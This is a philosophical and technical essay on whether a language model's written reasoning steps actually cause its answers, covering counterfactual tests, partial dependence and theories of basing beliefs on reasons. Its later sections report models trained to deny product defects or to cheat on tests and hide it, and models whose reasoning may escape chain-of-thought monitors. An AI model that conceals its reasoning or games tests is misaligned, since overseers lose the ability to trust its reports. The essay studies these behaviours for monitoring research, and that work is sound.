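These cases suggest a stronger requirement than counterfactual dependence. The answer must change to what the new premise supports when a premise changes in a way that matters, and should stay the same when the change is irrelevant.

Suppose a question asks how many chairs each room gets if a school removes 14 broken chairs and shares the rest equally among four rooms. The question doesn't give the total number of chairs, so a model looks it up in an inventory, writes "There are 54 chairs", "54 − 14 = 40" and "40 ÷ 4 = 10", and answers 10. An experimenter hides the inventory, changes the number in the first step, deletes the later steps and lets the model continue. If the new number is p, the changed step supports the answer (p − 14)/4. The table gives invented results for two models.

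| Chairs in the first step | Supported answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| 62 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 46 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 50 | 9 | 10 | 12 |

Model A changes its answer in three of the four runs, and Model B in all four. If we count only changes, B depends more on the step, scoring 100 per cent to A's 75. But A gives the supported answer, the one that follows from the number, three times and B never does, so under the stronger requirement A scores 75 per cent and B scores 0.

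As a control, the experimenter could change the first step to "There are 54 blue chairs". A model that reasons from the number should still answer 10. To test whether the model can be nudged toward an answer, the experimenter could add to the question that the caretaker expects ten chairs per room. A model that then answers 10 regardless of the number in the first step is fitting its steps to the answer the caretaker expects.

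Hiding the inventory prevents the model from correcting the false number, but it also leaves the model no other source for the number. A high score would therefore show that the model can work from a stated step, but not that it does so when the question contains everything it needs. The changed step must also be a premise. If the experimenter changed "each room gets 10" to "each room gets 12", a model could pass by copying.

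Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, scored an experiment this way. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model, to multiply four-digit numbers and to find the path through a grid of numbers with the largest sum. They then replaced one intermediate number at random, simulated what the result should become, and counted a success only if the model gave that result. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as the new digit required.

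The model succeeded less often on multiplication than on the grids. It failed most often by taking a shortcut. When multiplying a number by 1, for instance, the model seemed to copy that number and ignore the altered digit, even though the step just after the alteration had changed as expected. The experiment shows that a model can use written numbers much as a program uses its variables. Zhu and colleagues had trained this model on a fixed procedure for each task, so the result is weaker evidence about models that choose their own steps.

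RFEval, an experiment by Han and colleagues, comes close to testing the stronger requirement on a wider range of problems, because the model had to either follow the inserted argument coherently or identify its flaw. More of the failures came from incoherent outputs than from arguments that had no effect, so answers depended on the argument more often than they depended on it in the right way.

Training seems to affect the pass rate. In two families of small models, the rate fell from 60 to 46 per cent and from 61 to 51 per cent when reinforcement learning followed training on examples. Han and colleagues suggest that this reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and a suitable format, but not coherence between the steps and the answer.

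*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, uses a related test that changes the prompt. If a model's steps give the applicant's low income as the reason for refusing a loan, the experimenter raises the income in the prompt and checks whether the decision changes as the steps imply. This tests whether the steps correctly identify the deciding factor, but not whether the model used the steps, because the new income can affect the decision directly.

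### What the Taking Condition adds

A spreadsheet meets the stronger requirement. If someone changes the number of chairs in one cell, the number per room changes to exactly what the new figure supports. Defenders of the Taking Condition would deny that the spreadsheet reasons. Boghossian holds that reasoning is something a thinker does to work out what follows from their beliefs. He quotes Philip Pettit, who argues that a robot without attitudes towards propositions cannot reason, because it cannot ask itself whether one proposition is consistent with another.

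Ye describes a person who believes that "all humans are mortal" but does not see that this supports "I am mortal". A glitch in the person's brain makes the first belief cause the second. The premise does support the conclusion, but the person has not drawn the conclusion from it. Even if the glitch regularly produced the right conclusion from every similar premise, the person would still lack the belief that the premise supports the conclusion.

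Boghossian makes a similar point about a person who claims to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from the axioms, but an ordinary person cannot see that without the steps in between, so Boghossian thinks the jump could not be an inference at all.

The Taking Condition also distinguishes thinkers who give the same answers. Boghossian contrasts a mathematician, who takes the premises to guarantee a conclusion, with a scientist, who takes them only to make it likely. The mathematician should worry on learning that the conclusion does not strictly follow, but the scientist need not. Yet the two could give the same answer after every change to the premises. An experimenter could ask a model which kind of support it took the premises to give, but would then have to test whether the reply had anything to do with the original answer.

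## What partial dependence implies

In experiments, a model's answers usually depend on its stated steps only some of the time. GPT-4 is typical: it changed its answer only 30 per cent of the time when Paul and colleagues gave it steps written for an altered question. Such a figure is an average over many questions, so very different patterns of dependence can produce it.

### Two ways to reach 30 per cent

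Suppose an experimenter asks a model 100 questions, once with steps and once without, and 30 of the answers differ. This result could arise in two ways. In the split case, 30 answers depend wholly on the steps and the other 70 do not depend on them. In the uniform case, every answer depends on the steps to the same extent. For each question, the model always gives a particular answer after its steps but gives that answer with probability 0.7 without them, so removing the steps lowers the probability of each answer by 0.3.

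Distinguishing these cases takes at least two passes through the questions. In the split case, the same 30 answers change on the second pass. In the uniform case, about 30 answers change on the second pass, but only about nine of them (0.3 × 0.3 × 100) also changed on the first. After ten passes, the split case leaves 70 questions whose answers never changed. The uniform case leaves about three, since the chance that an answer stays the same through all ten passes is 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028.

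The same contrast appears in the effects on single questions. With Q, S and A again standing for the question, the steps and the answer, the effect on question i is

dᵢ = p(Aᵢ | Qᵢ, Sᵢ) − p(Aᵢ | Qᵢ).

The mean effect is 0.3 in both the uniform case, where every effect is 0.3, and the split case, where 30% of the effects are 1 and the rest are 0. The standard deviation is 0 in the uniform case and about 0.46 in the split case.

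Repeating the questions does not help if the model always picks its most likely answer, because every pass gives the same result. Suppose each question has two options, and the steps always raise the probability of the model's answer by 0.3. Removing the steps changes the answer only if its probability with the steps was between 0.5 and 0.8. If 30 of the 100 questions fall in that range, 30 answers change, even though the steps had the same effect on all 100. An experimenter who only counts changed answers would mistake this for the split case. Recording the probabilities avoids this mistake, because it shows the same 0.3 drop on every question.

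### What the published distributions show

Answers do not depend on the stated steps to the same degree across different kinds of question. In the truncation test by Lanham and colleagues, cutting the steps short changed far more answers on algebra problems than on easy science questions.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how effects are distributed within a chain of thought. They had Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters solve 180 mathematics problems ten times each. At every step, they let the model continue 50 times and recorded what share of the continuations reached the original chain's answer. They call a step consequential if it very probably shifted that share by more than 0.1.

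Steps that the answer depended on were fairly rare, and reading the text was a poor way to find them. In one geometry problem, a model wrote twice that it might have set the problem up wrongly. The first of these steps had no effect on the final answer, but the second exposed a sign error in a point's coordinates and raised the probability of that answer from about 52 to 94 per cent.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) used the same measure on OpenAI's open models. On graduate-level science questions, 42 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's chains had at least one consequential stretch of text. On a set of ethical judgments, the figure for the smaller gpt-oss-20b was 15 per cent. Both figures would be close to 100 per cent if every chain raised the probability of its answer by 0.3 in a single jump.

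These results, the two peaks in gpt-oss-20b's confidence and the small share of steps with high True-Thinking Scores all favour something like the split case, but they don't establish it. A chain that raises the probability of its answer by 0.3 in thirty small increments contains no consequential step. In incorrect answers by the smallest Qwen3 model with its thinking mode on, Du and colleagues found gradual rises more often than sudden ones (59 against 24 per cent). The model could also keep writing after each cut, so even where a chain had no consequential step, the model may still have needed some steps, though not those particular ones. The effects clearly differ a great deal between questions, but many probably lie between 0 and 1.

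### Larger models and easier problems

Much of the difference in dependence between questions comes from how hard they are for the model. Lanham and colleagues measured how often models of several sizes gave a different answer when they wrote steps than when they did not. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On six of them, it also changed its answer more often than the smaller models did. Those smaller models gained little or no accuracy from writing steps, so they probably could not use them well. Dependence therefore seems to rise with ability at first and then fall.

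Lanham and colleagues had the models add up 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits, so that only the difficulty varied. Larger models depended less on their stated steps for each kind of sum, and each model depended less on them when the sums were easier.

Some of this decline is a matter of arithmetic, as on ARC Easy, where the model was nearly always right either way. If a model is right on a share a₀ of the questions without steps and a₁ with them, the share of answers that change cannot exceed

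(1 − a₀) + (1 − a₁).

On a fixed set of questions, an abler model will therefore usually look less dependent.

Paul and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite. When they gave models the wrong steps for GSM8K problems, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters lost 27.5 points of accuracy and Llama 3 with 70 billion lost 57.2. The two models belong to different generations, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. The result is also consistent with dependence that rises with model size and then falls, if the smaller model was too weak to use steps well.

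Llama 3's loss of accuracy shrank from 67 points on problems that took two steps to 37.5 on those that took six and zero on those that took seven. Paul and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning is less faithful. But loss of accuracy is a poor measure of faithfulness on long problems, because a model that often fails them even with its own steps has little accuracy to lose. Du and colleagues avoided this by checking whether the model reached the same answer as before, right or wrong. With thinking mode off, they found a consequential step in nearly all responses to AIME competition problems, but in far fewer responses to the easier GSM8K problems.

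Du and colleagues also examined why larger models do better. They counted the responses in which the model was more likely than not to reach the right answer from the first step onwards. The share of such responses rose from 25 to 39 per cent between the smallest and the largest model, and from 24 to 61 per cent when the smallest used its thinking mode. They infer that such problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". This goes too far, because the model wrote out further steps in all these trials. The result shows only that the model would probably have found some route to the answer, and it might have failed without any steps.

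In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute directly measured what models can do without steps by giving them mathematics problems and allowing no written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any earlier model in the tests could solve were estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

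In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that the ability to solve problems without written steps improves when the base model, the network before its training as an assistant, has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some changes to the network's architecture also improve this ability. Base models are trained mainly to predict text, so the ability is likely to keep growing even if no developer seeks it. Answers to problems on which today's models need their steps may then stop showing any dependence on them.

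Harder problems will still show dependence on reasoning steps. In Greenblatt's experiment with filler, reasoning at length raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 45 points, so at least about 45 in every 100 of its answers must have depended on having steps.

### Does the abler model reason less?

These findings imply that a more capable model can fail the criterion while a less capable one meets it. Suppose an older model solves the bakery problem only when it can write out its four steps, while a newer one writes the same steps but answers £10 with or without them. By the criterion, only the older model reasoned from its steps. Yet the newer model is better at the task, so it would be strange to call it the poorer reasoner.

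One reply is that the newer model now reasons inside the network. A person who does a sum in her head and then writes out the working for a teacher has reasoned, though not from what she wrote. Brauer and colleagues recovered intermediate results from rows of dots, which shows that networks can work this way. The model might answer a well-known problem from memory, but that is less likely for a new problem that would take a good student 40 minutes. On this view, the criterion is right about the written steps but shouldn't be treated as a test of reasoning in general.

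Another reply is that the model still takes its answer from the steps but could now reach it without them. An accountant may add up a column on paper that she could add in her head, and her total still comes from the paper. If the newer model is like her, this is a case of pre-emption, and the criterion is wrong even about the written steps.

Corruption tests may not distinguish these explanations, because a more capable model is also more likely to correct a false step. Paul and colleagues report that GPT-4 often recognized the wrong steps for a mathematics problem and wrote correct ones instead, which lowered its score.

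One could also accept that a model reasons less when its answers depend less on its stated steps. An adult who knows that seven eights are 56 no longer works it out, and we don't consider that a fault. It is plausible that a model similarly recalls the answers to easy science questions, but much less plausible that it does so for hard problems that are new to it.

### Training models to depend on their steps

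If dependence declines as models improve, developers might try to restore it by training. Paul and colleagues made an early attempt with a method called FRODO, which uses two small models. One learns to write correct steps in preference to irrelevant steps and to steps that lead to another answer. The other learns to answer from the steps it receives. Its training rewards the correct answer y after correct steps r, but it also rewards a different answer y′ after the altered steps r′, by minimising

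−log p(y | x, r) − log p(y′ | x, r′),

where x is the question. A further term widens the gap between the correct answer's scores after r and after r′.

One test of the method used StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions that includes the one about Poseidon and Vulcan. After training with the method, altering the steps lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 points after ordinary training on steps. On another set, QuaRel, the drop grew only from 29.2 to 31.2 points.

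The larger gain may not reflect greater dependence, because the model's accuracy on StrategyQA also rose, from 65.1 to 82.1 per cent, which left more room for it to fall. If the losses were measured from those accuracies, each model lost about half its accuracy. The training also teaches a model to follow altered steps even where the question contradicts them, which a careful reasoner would refuse to do.

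Anwar and colleagues avoid false steps altogether. Their aim is to help people and programs that watch a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, and they reward the model when its steps carry information about its output. For each question, the model writes n chains and outputs. The reward for chain Sᵢ and output Aᵢ is

log p(Aᵢ | Q, Sᵢ) − log [ (1/n) Σₖ p(Aᵢ | Q, Sₖ) ],

divided by the length of the output. It is high when an output is much more probable after its own chain than after the others. With two chains, an answer that has probability 0.9 after its own and 0.1 after the other earns log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. An answer with the same probability after both earns nothing. A penalty discourages the model from changing how it responds to a given chain, so that it does not invent a private code.

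To see whether dependence had risen, they used a truncation measure from *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026). The measure compares the probability of an outcome after each cut with its probability after the full chain, and averages the differences on a scale from 0 to about 0.69.

| Model before the new training | Score before | Score after |
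|---|---|---|
| Customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects | 0.034 | 0.094 |
| Programming model that had learned to cheat on tests and hide it | 0.022 | 0.135 |

The scores rose about threefold and sixfold but remained in the lowest fifth of the scale. Before the experiment began, both models had also learned to conceal what they were doing, so some of the increase may restore what that earlier training had destroyed. On three sets of harmful requests, where the outcome was whether the model gave an unsafe answer, dependence did not rise.

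The evidence for ordinary models is weaker. For gpt-oss-120b, the share of chains with a consequential stretch rose from 41.9 per cent to at most 45.5 per cent, and the margins of error overlap widely. On the ethical judgments, the share rose from 15 to 18 per cent, while the chains nearly doubled in length.

Such a reward might teach a model to state its answer early and copy it. Anwar and colleagues checked this on 50 science questions. Replacing the whole chain with the answer raised the reward only from 0.100 to 0.103, and placing the answer after an unrelated chain made the reward negative. Copying therefore added little reward, although about a third of the programming model's chains contained copied output.

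Exchanging chains between the programming model's earlier and later versions showed that most of the improvement came from the new chains. The earlier version wrote correct programs when given the later version's chains. Training had mainly changed which steps the model wrote, and much less how it responded to a given set of steps. An answer can therefore come to depend more on the steps because they now contain information the model uses.

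### Threshold, degree or contribution

If the steps have some effect on an answer but do not determine it, whether they meet the causal condition depends on how one treats partial effects.

A threshold turns degrees of dependence into a yes or a no. Du and colleagues set theirs at a shift of 0.1, and Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. The choice of threshold hardly matters in the split case, where any value between 0 and 1 picks out the same 30 answers, but it determines the result in the uniform case, where 0.1 admits all 100 answers and 0.5 admits none. Nothing in the idea of reasoning favours either figure. The choice of 0.1 has more to do with measurement, because a share estimated from 50 continuations has a standard error of up to 0.07.

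Applying a threshold to the average is worse. With a threshold of 0.1 and an average of 0.3, the model would count as having reasoned from its steps on all 100 questions, including the 70 in the split case where the steps made no difference.

Treating reasoning as a matter of degree avoids drawing an arbitrary line. In the uniform case, the model then reasoned from its steps to degree 0.3 on every question, but it is unclear what this means for a single answer. The steps and the model's memory may both have contributed to the answer in every run, or the steps may have determined it in 30 per cent of runs and memory in the rest. This is the same question that arose about the 100 answers, now applied to repeated runs of one question. Because both possibilities give the same probabilities, only evidence from inside the network could distinguish them.

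The remaining position is that a step only has to contribute to an answer to be one of its grounds. People often hold a belief for several reasons. A juror may believe that a defendant is guilty because of a fingerprint and a witness. The fingerprint is one of her reasons, even though without it she would still believe he was guilty and only be less sure. By the same standard, steps that raise the probability of an answer from 0.7 to 1 can be among its grounds, even though the model would usually have given that answer without them.

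### Measuring a contribution

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, quotes writers who call it a scalar relation and others who insist that a condition either was a cause or was not. Kaiserman thinks that several events together either cause an effect or do not, but that some of them may contribute more than others. He argues that courts should therefore make a wrongdoer pay only for the share of the harm that the wrongdoing contributed.

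Partial dependence fits the causal condition well. The condition concerns whether the steps were among the causes of the answer, and how much they contributed is a separate question. For example, a juror who gives more weight to a witness than to a fingerprint can still be reasoning from the fingerprint.

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to calculate a cause's degree of responsibility for an effect. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the effect depend on the cause. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has degree 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result by switching. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each supporter has degree 1/6.

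The formula gives sensible results for redundant chains. If a chain states the figure of 40 rolls in three places and the model needs only one of them, deleting any single statement doesn't change the answer. The answer depends on a given statement only once the other two are deleted, so each has degree 1/3. A test that deleted only one statement at a time would give each a degree of zero.

In the split case, the formula gives the steps degree 1 for each of the 30 dependent answers. For each of the other 70, the degree is 1/2 if the steps and recall were both at work and either alone was enough, because the answer would depend on the steps if recall were switched off. The degree is 0 if the steps could not have produced the answer. The total for the 100 questions may therefore be anywhere from 30 to 65. The problem of idle steps remains, because steps that could have produced the answer but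 did not may also receive 1/2.

For the uniform case, a measure based on probabilities is more natural. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, credits each cause with its average effect over every order in which the causes could be added. Lanham and colleagues mention that Leo Gao had used it in 2023 to show that some tokens in a chain matter far more than others. Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives its answer with these probabilities:

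| What the model sees besides the options | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| Neither the question nor the steps | 0.25 |
| Only the question | 0.70 |
| Only the steps | 0.90 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The steps contribute 0.30 when added after the question and 0.65 when added before it. Their Shapley value is the average, 0.475, compared with 0.275 for the question, so they are credited with about 63 per cent of the rise from 0.25 to 1. The usual experiment removes the steps and leaves the question in place, so it measures only the 0.30. A shift of that size can therefore occur even when the steps contribute more than the question. However, the 0.65 comes from a situation that never arose, in which the model had the steps but no question, so the Shapley value partly credits the steps for what they could have done.

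The positions give these verdicts on the 100 answers:

| Position | Split case | Uniform case |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at a shift of 0.1 | 30 answers meet the condition | 100 meet it |
| Threshold at a shift of 0.5 | 30 meet it | None meets it |
| Matter of degree | 30 meet it fully, 70 not at all | 100 meet it to degree 0.3 |
| Contributory cause is enough | At least 30 meet it | 100 meet it |

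The contributory view best fits how people treat beliefs that rest on several reasons. It does not need a precise threshold, but without some minimum contribution, nearly every step would count. A step must also contribute as a premise rather than as a cue, since a cue can shift the answer's probability by 0.3 just as easily.

The words "at least" in the table mark the main difference between the contributory view and the other positions. A threshold or scale of dependence gives the 70 unchanged answers a definite zero, but the contributory view leaves their status open, because the steps may have helped produce some of them even though the model would have given the same answers without those steps.

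## Whether causally idle steps can count as reasoning

Some unneeded steps help to produce an answer, but others are causally idle. In one version of the hexagon example, the model recalls 720 degrees and does not use the derivation it writes. The derivation still proves the answer, and the model may in some sense register that it does. Philosophers have argued about a similar case, involving a man, since 1971.

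### The superstitious lawyer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Keith Lehrer's example of a lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. The evidence points to the client in the first seven, and everyone believes he committed the eighth too. The lawyer, who has absolute faith in tarot cards, believes the client is innocent of the eighth because the cards indicate it. He then reexamines the evidence, finds a long, complicated argument that proves the client innocent of that murder, and recognizes that it does. But the murders were so grisly that he badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found. The argument alone could not overcome this wish, so only the cards cause his belief.

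Lehrer thought that the argument could nevertheless give the lawyer knowledge. If he was right, and a justified belief must be based on a good reason, a belief can be based on an argument that does not cause it. Alvin Goldman disagreed. He found it "intuitively wrong" to say that the lawyer knows or justifiably believes that his client is innocent if he forms that belief solely because of the cards. In the hexagon case, Lehrer would likewise accept that the derivation could be the model's reason for answering 720, while Goldman would deny this, however good the derivation is.

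Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, discusses Robert Audi's arguments for Goldman's side, which mostly concern luck. Audi argues that with different cards, the lawyer would have believed his client was guilty, and that he would have trusted the cards even if they had been wrong. Korcz replies that Lehrer could have stipulated that the cards were completely reliable and that the lawyer knew this. A model's memory of a textbook fact is much like a reliable deck of cards, so Audi's arguments have little force against the model. Goldman's objection still applies, because it concerns what determined the belief, regardless of whether that source was reliable.

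### An argument that would have worked

Marshall Swain tried to keep Lehrer's verdict within a broadly causal theory. On his account, a belief is based on a reason if the reason either caused the belief or is what he calls a pseudo-overdeterminant of it. A reason is a pseudo-overdeterminant if it would have caused the belief had the belief's actual causes not occurred, with the reason and the belief both still present and as little else as possible changed.

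The argument passes this test in the lawyer's case. Without the cards, he could believe in his client's innocence only if he had no strong wish for the client to be guilty, and then nothing would stop the argument from convincing him.

Roughly the same test would be to make a model unlearn the answer 720 and then give it its original steps. If the model answers 720 again, Swain's theory implies that its idle steps were already among its reasons before the unlearning.

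Jonathan Kvanvig pointed out that the lawyer might also have visited a fortune teller, who told him that his client was innocent. Without the cards, the fortune teller would have caused his belief, and the argument would still have had no effect. Korcz agrees that Swain must allow us to remove the fortune teller as well. A model may likewise have several backups. If it couldn't recall the answer, it might multiply 4 by 180 inside the network and still not use its text, so the experimenter would have to disable this calculation too.

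Joseph Tolliver's objection is more serious. A student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. She bases her belief about the period on her belief about the length, not the other way round. But she also knows how to calculate a length from a period. Swain's theory counts her belief about the period as one of her reasons for believing the length, because it could have given her the length if the measurement had not.

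Text that a model writes after settling on an answer often has this structure. Suppose the model recalls 720 and then writes "720 ÷ 180 = 4, which is the number of triangles". The 720 in this line came from the answer. If the model couldn't recall the answer, it could recover 720 from the line, so on Swain's theory the line is a reason for the answer it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Swain could exclude cases in which the thinker would need a further inference. That might deal with the pendulum case, but it would also exclude any derivation that the model would have to work through if it couldn't recall the answer.

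Korcz adds the case of a doubtful lawyer. The card reading makes her think that her client is innocent purely because of his character, so she dismisses good evidence that he could not have obtained the murder weapon. Without the cards, she would not doubt this evidence, and it would convince her. Swain's theory then implies that her belief is based on evidence she has rejected. How a thinker would have used a reason in other circumstances is therefore a poor guide to how she actually used it. Similarly, a model could write out a sound derivation, call it mistaken, and give the same answer on other grounds.

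### Seeing that the steps support the answer

On doxastic theories of basing, a belief is based on a reason if the thinker believes that the reason supports it. The lawyer's belief that his client is innocent is therefore based on the argument, because he believes that the argument proves it, whatever caused his belief. To handle the pendulum case, Tolliver's version adds that, roughly, the thinker must become more confident in the belief on first accepting the reason. The calculated period fails this condition as a reason for the student's belief about the length, because the student needed the length to calculate it.

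In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter defend a doxastic view with a simpler case, in which brain scientists have made all evidence about a client's guilt causally inert for his lawyer. She reasons carefully, sees that the evidence shows he is innocent, and would let it affect her belief if she could. Bondy and Carter think that she has inferred his innocence, and that inferring a conclusion from premises is enough to base it on them.

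Bondy and Carter also refine the idea of taking premises to support a conclusion. The thinker must believe that her own belief in the premises supports her own belief in the conclusion. This requirement is meant to exclude Ram Neta's character Roderick, who learns on his deathbed that his one achievement, a solution to a philosophical problem, has failed. He believes that this failure shows his life was worthless. He falls into despair, which makes him believe that his life was worthless. In their view, Roderick has not connected his own belief that the solution failed to his own belief that his life was worthless.

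Bondy and Carter disagree with Boghossian about whether an inference must have a causal effect on belief. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, reports general agreement that in inference, accepting the premise must cause the thinker to accept the conclusion. The brain scientists' lawyer also meets only half of the Taking Condition, because she takes the evidence to support her conclusion but does not draw the conclusion for that reason. Bondy and Carter ask why causal inertness should matter when an inference is otherwise normal. A defender of the causal condition can answer that a normal inference includes drawing the conclusion, and that the lawyer already believed hers for some other reason.

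Doxastic theories also have trouble with beliefs about support that have the wrong source. Ezekiel belongs to a cult and accepts whatever its leader tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It would be odd to say that his belief about what he had for breakfast is now based on his belief in God. A model would be in a similar position if it repeated a claim from its instructions that its steps always support its answers.

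On Korcz's own theory, a person's belief can be based on a reason that did not cause it if the person also believes that the reason supports it. But this belief about support must itself come from the reason and the belief it concerns, and Ezekiel's came from the cult leader. The requirement suggests testing idle steps by changing "four triangles" to "five triangles" in the finished derivation and checking whether the model still treats it as sound, regardless of whether its answer changes. If the model then writes "which confirms 720", it has not assessed the derivation. If it objects, it has at least read the derivation, although the objection might also have no effect on the answer, and philosophers would still dispute whether the model has any beliefs.

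Bondy and Carter concede that cases like the lawyer's may have to be exceptional, because the ability to infer may depend on normally adjusting one's beliefs to the evidence. If so, a model answering an easy problem could be like the lawyer only if its answers depend on its steps in other cases, such as hard problems.

### Checks that find nothing

Some steps seem idle only because nothing went wrong. After reaching £10 in the bakery problem, a model might write "Check: 5 bags hold 15 rolls, 15 + 25 = 40, and five trays of eight make 40". There is no error to find, so deleting the check would not change the answer. But if the model had begun with 46 rolls and reached £14, the same check would have exposed the mistake, so the answer does depend on the check's result.

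Testing this requires some runs with a planted error for the check to find and others with sound working. In each group, the experimenter lets the model check its work in some runs and makes it answer at once in the rest. The table gives invented results for a model whose check works.

| Working so far | Right answers with a check (%) | Right answers without a check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 98 | 98 |
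| Contains a planted error | 85 | 25 |

The check adds 60 percentage points when the working is flawed and nothing when it is sound. If the check were decorative, it would make no difference in either row. Two controls would make the result more convincing. Replacing the check with filler of the same length would show whether the model only needed more room to compute. The experimenter could also let the model write its check and then replace the sentence that reports the error with "everything agrees". If the model still corrected its answer, the correction must have come from elsewhere in the text or from inside the network.

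Existing experiments give partial support. Von Recum and colleagues recorded a burst of doubt after planted errors, which shows that expressions of doubt respond to mistakes, and Boppana and colleagues found less backtracking in chains where the model was confident throughout. But the correct self-checks that Zhao and colleagues collected had failed to prevent wrong answers. The distilled models that Phan and colleagues tested mostly corrected planted errors only after the chain had ended, so checks in the chain did not protect them.

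A check that would have caught an error makes a correct answer less a matter of luck, but it is not a premise from which the model derived the answer. The superstitious lawyer lacks this protection against luck. Bondy and Carter doubt that he has knowledge, because he could easily have drawn a different card.

A check can do more than this if it gives the answer a new basis. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, says that inference can change the basis of an existing belief. A student who has memorised the answer 720 and then works it out may go on believing it because of her derivation. In his 2019 paper, Boghossian adds that a belief keeps its original basis unless the thinker explicitly reconsiders the matter. A model that writes "let me double-check" appears to reconsider. If its derivation then helps to sustain the answer, the derivation is no longer idle. Otherwise,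 the answer keeps its original basis despite the apparent check.

### Inference from one step to the next

A step that has no effect on the final answer may still be inferred from earlier steps. DeepSeek-R1's 85 unneeded steps about the domain of log x² included several derivations, each with its own premises and conclusion. Boghossian allows inference from suppositions as well as beliefs, so a model that writes "suppose log means the natural logarithm" could begin an inference whose result it never uses.

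An experimenter can test for a causal link between two steps by changing the first and checking whether the second changes. In some of Zhu and colleagues' multiplication runs, an altered digit affected the next step but not the final result, so the causal condition can hold between steps even when it fails for the answer. Each link between steps still has to meet the same standards as a link to the final answer, because a model can copy an intermediate result or produce it by association.

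This also suggests a better description of the superstitious lawyer, who has two beliefs that are easy to confuse. The argument caused his belief that it proves his client innocent, but the cards caused his belief that his client is innocent. Much of the appeal of Lehrer's verdict comes from the quality of the lawyer's work. Goldman can accept that the lawyer reasoned at length and well, and deny only that he reasoned his way to the second belief.

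A chain of thought may therefore contain much reasoning without including the model's reason for its answer. The idle derivation is relevant evidence of whether the model can follow an argument about triangles, but it is misleading as an explanation of why the model answered 720.

### Text as a record of an inference

A model might also carry out an inference inside the network and then write it down. In that case, the same internal process causes both the written steps and the answer. The steps record a real inference even though they have no effect on the answer.

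Text that preserves something can still play a causal role in reasoning. Boghossian discusses proofs too long to hold in mind, where a mathematician has to write down the early steps and look back at them, so the writing supplies links in the proof. Here, "record" means text that the model never needs to consult.

To show that a chain of thought is such a record, an experimenter would have to find the inference inside the network. In the bakery problem, the experimenter would look for a representation of the 40 rolls before the model writes "5 × 8 = 40", change it to 46, and see what the model writes next. If the model writes 46 and answers £14, the text and the answer have a common source. If it answers £14 but still writes 40, the text does not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

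Brauer and colleagues have shown part of this by finding intermediate results at rows of dots and swapping them. But dots state nothing, so there was no report to compare with the calculation. The unlearning experiments of Tutek and colleagues did involve written steps, but they do not show that the network uses the knowledge in those steps in the order the text presents it.

A person can also infer a conclusion from good evidence and then sincerely misreport how they reached it. In one of Korcz's examples, Wiley has looked at pictures of roadrunners for so long that his head is full of them. He sees a blur cross a desert road and correctly infers that it was a roadrunner from his knowledge that most small blurs there are roadrunners. When someone asks him how he knows, he cites a clear view of the bird that he never had.

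Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, warns against assuming that a written argument has an inner counterpart. He says philosophers find premises and conclusions in a scientist's treatise or a detective's report, and then suppose that matching acts must have taken place in the author's mind, as a footprint shows that a foot was there. Ryle calls words such as "judgment" and "deduction" "referees' nouns", terms for assessing finished work rather than for describing how someone produced it. The warning applies well to language models, because a network trained on millions of finished arguments can write another one however it reached its answer. But experimenters can examine the network, so they can investigate whether a particular argument had an inner counterpart.

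### Reasons that are not causes

Some philosophers would say that these searches for a cause are irrelevant. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) recalls that when he began to write about action, many philosophers denied that reasons were causes. He names Wittgenstein's Blue and Brown Books, which circulated from the mid-1930s, as an influential source of one of their main arguments.

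In the Blue Book, Wittgenstein imagines showing someone a colour sample, telling him the colour is called red, and later ordering him to paint a red patch. The man might copy the sample. Or he might paint the patch without thinking and, when asked why he chose that colour, point out that it matches the sample. In both cases he gives a reason, because giving a reason means showing a way that leads to the action, whether he went that way or only could have under accepted rules. A claim about the cause of an action, by contrast, is a hypothesis that needs evidence from experience.

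On this view, the idle derivation gives a reason for 720 because it leads from the question to that answer by accepted rules. But Wittgenstein distinguishes between the two painters, and calls the second man's reason a justification after the event. He draws a similar distinction with a pupil who has to square 1, 2, 3 and 4 and writes 1, 4, 9 and 16. The pupil's answer agrees with the rule for squaring and with any number of other rules, but the rule for squaring is involved in what he did only if an expression of it formed part of his calculation. So someone who accepts Wittgenstein's account of reasons can still ask whether the model's derivation was involved in its answer or only agrees with it.

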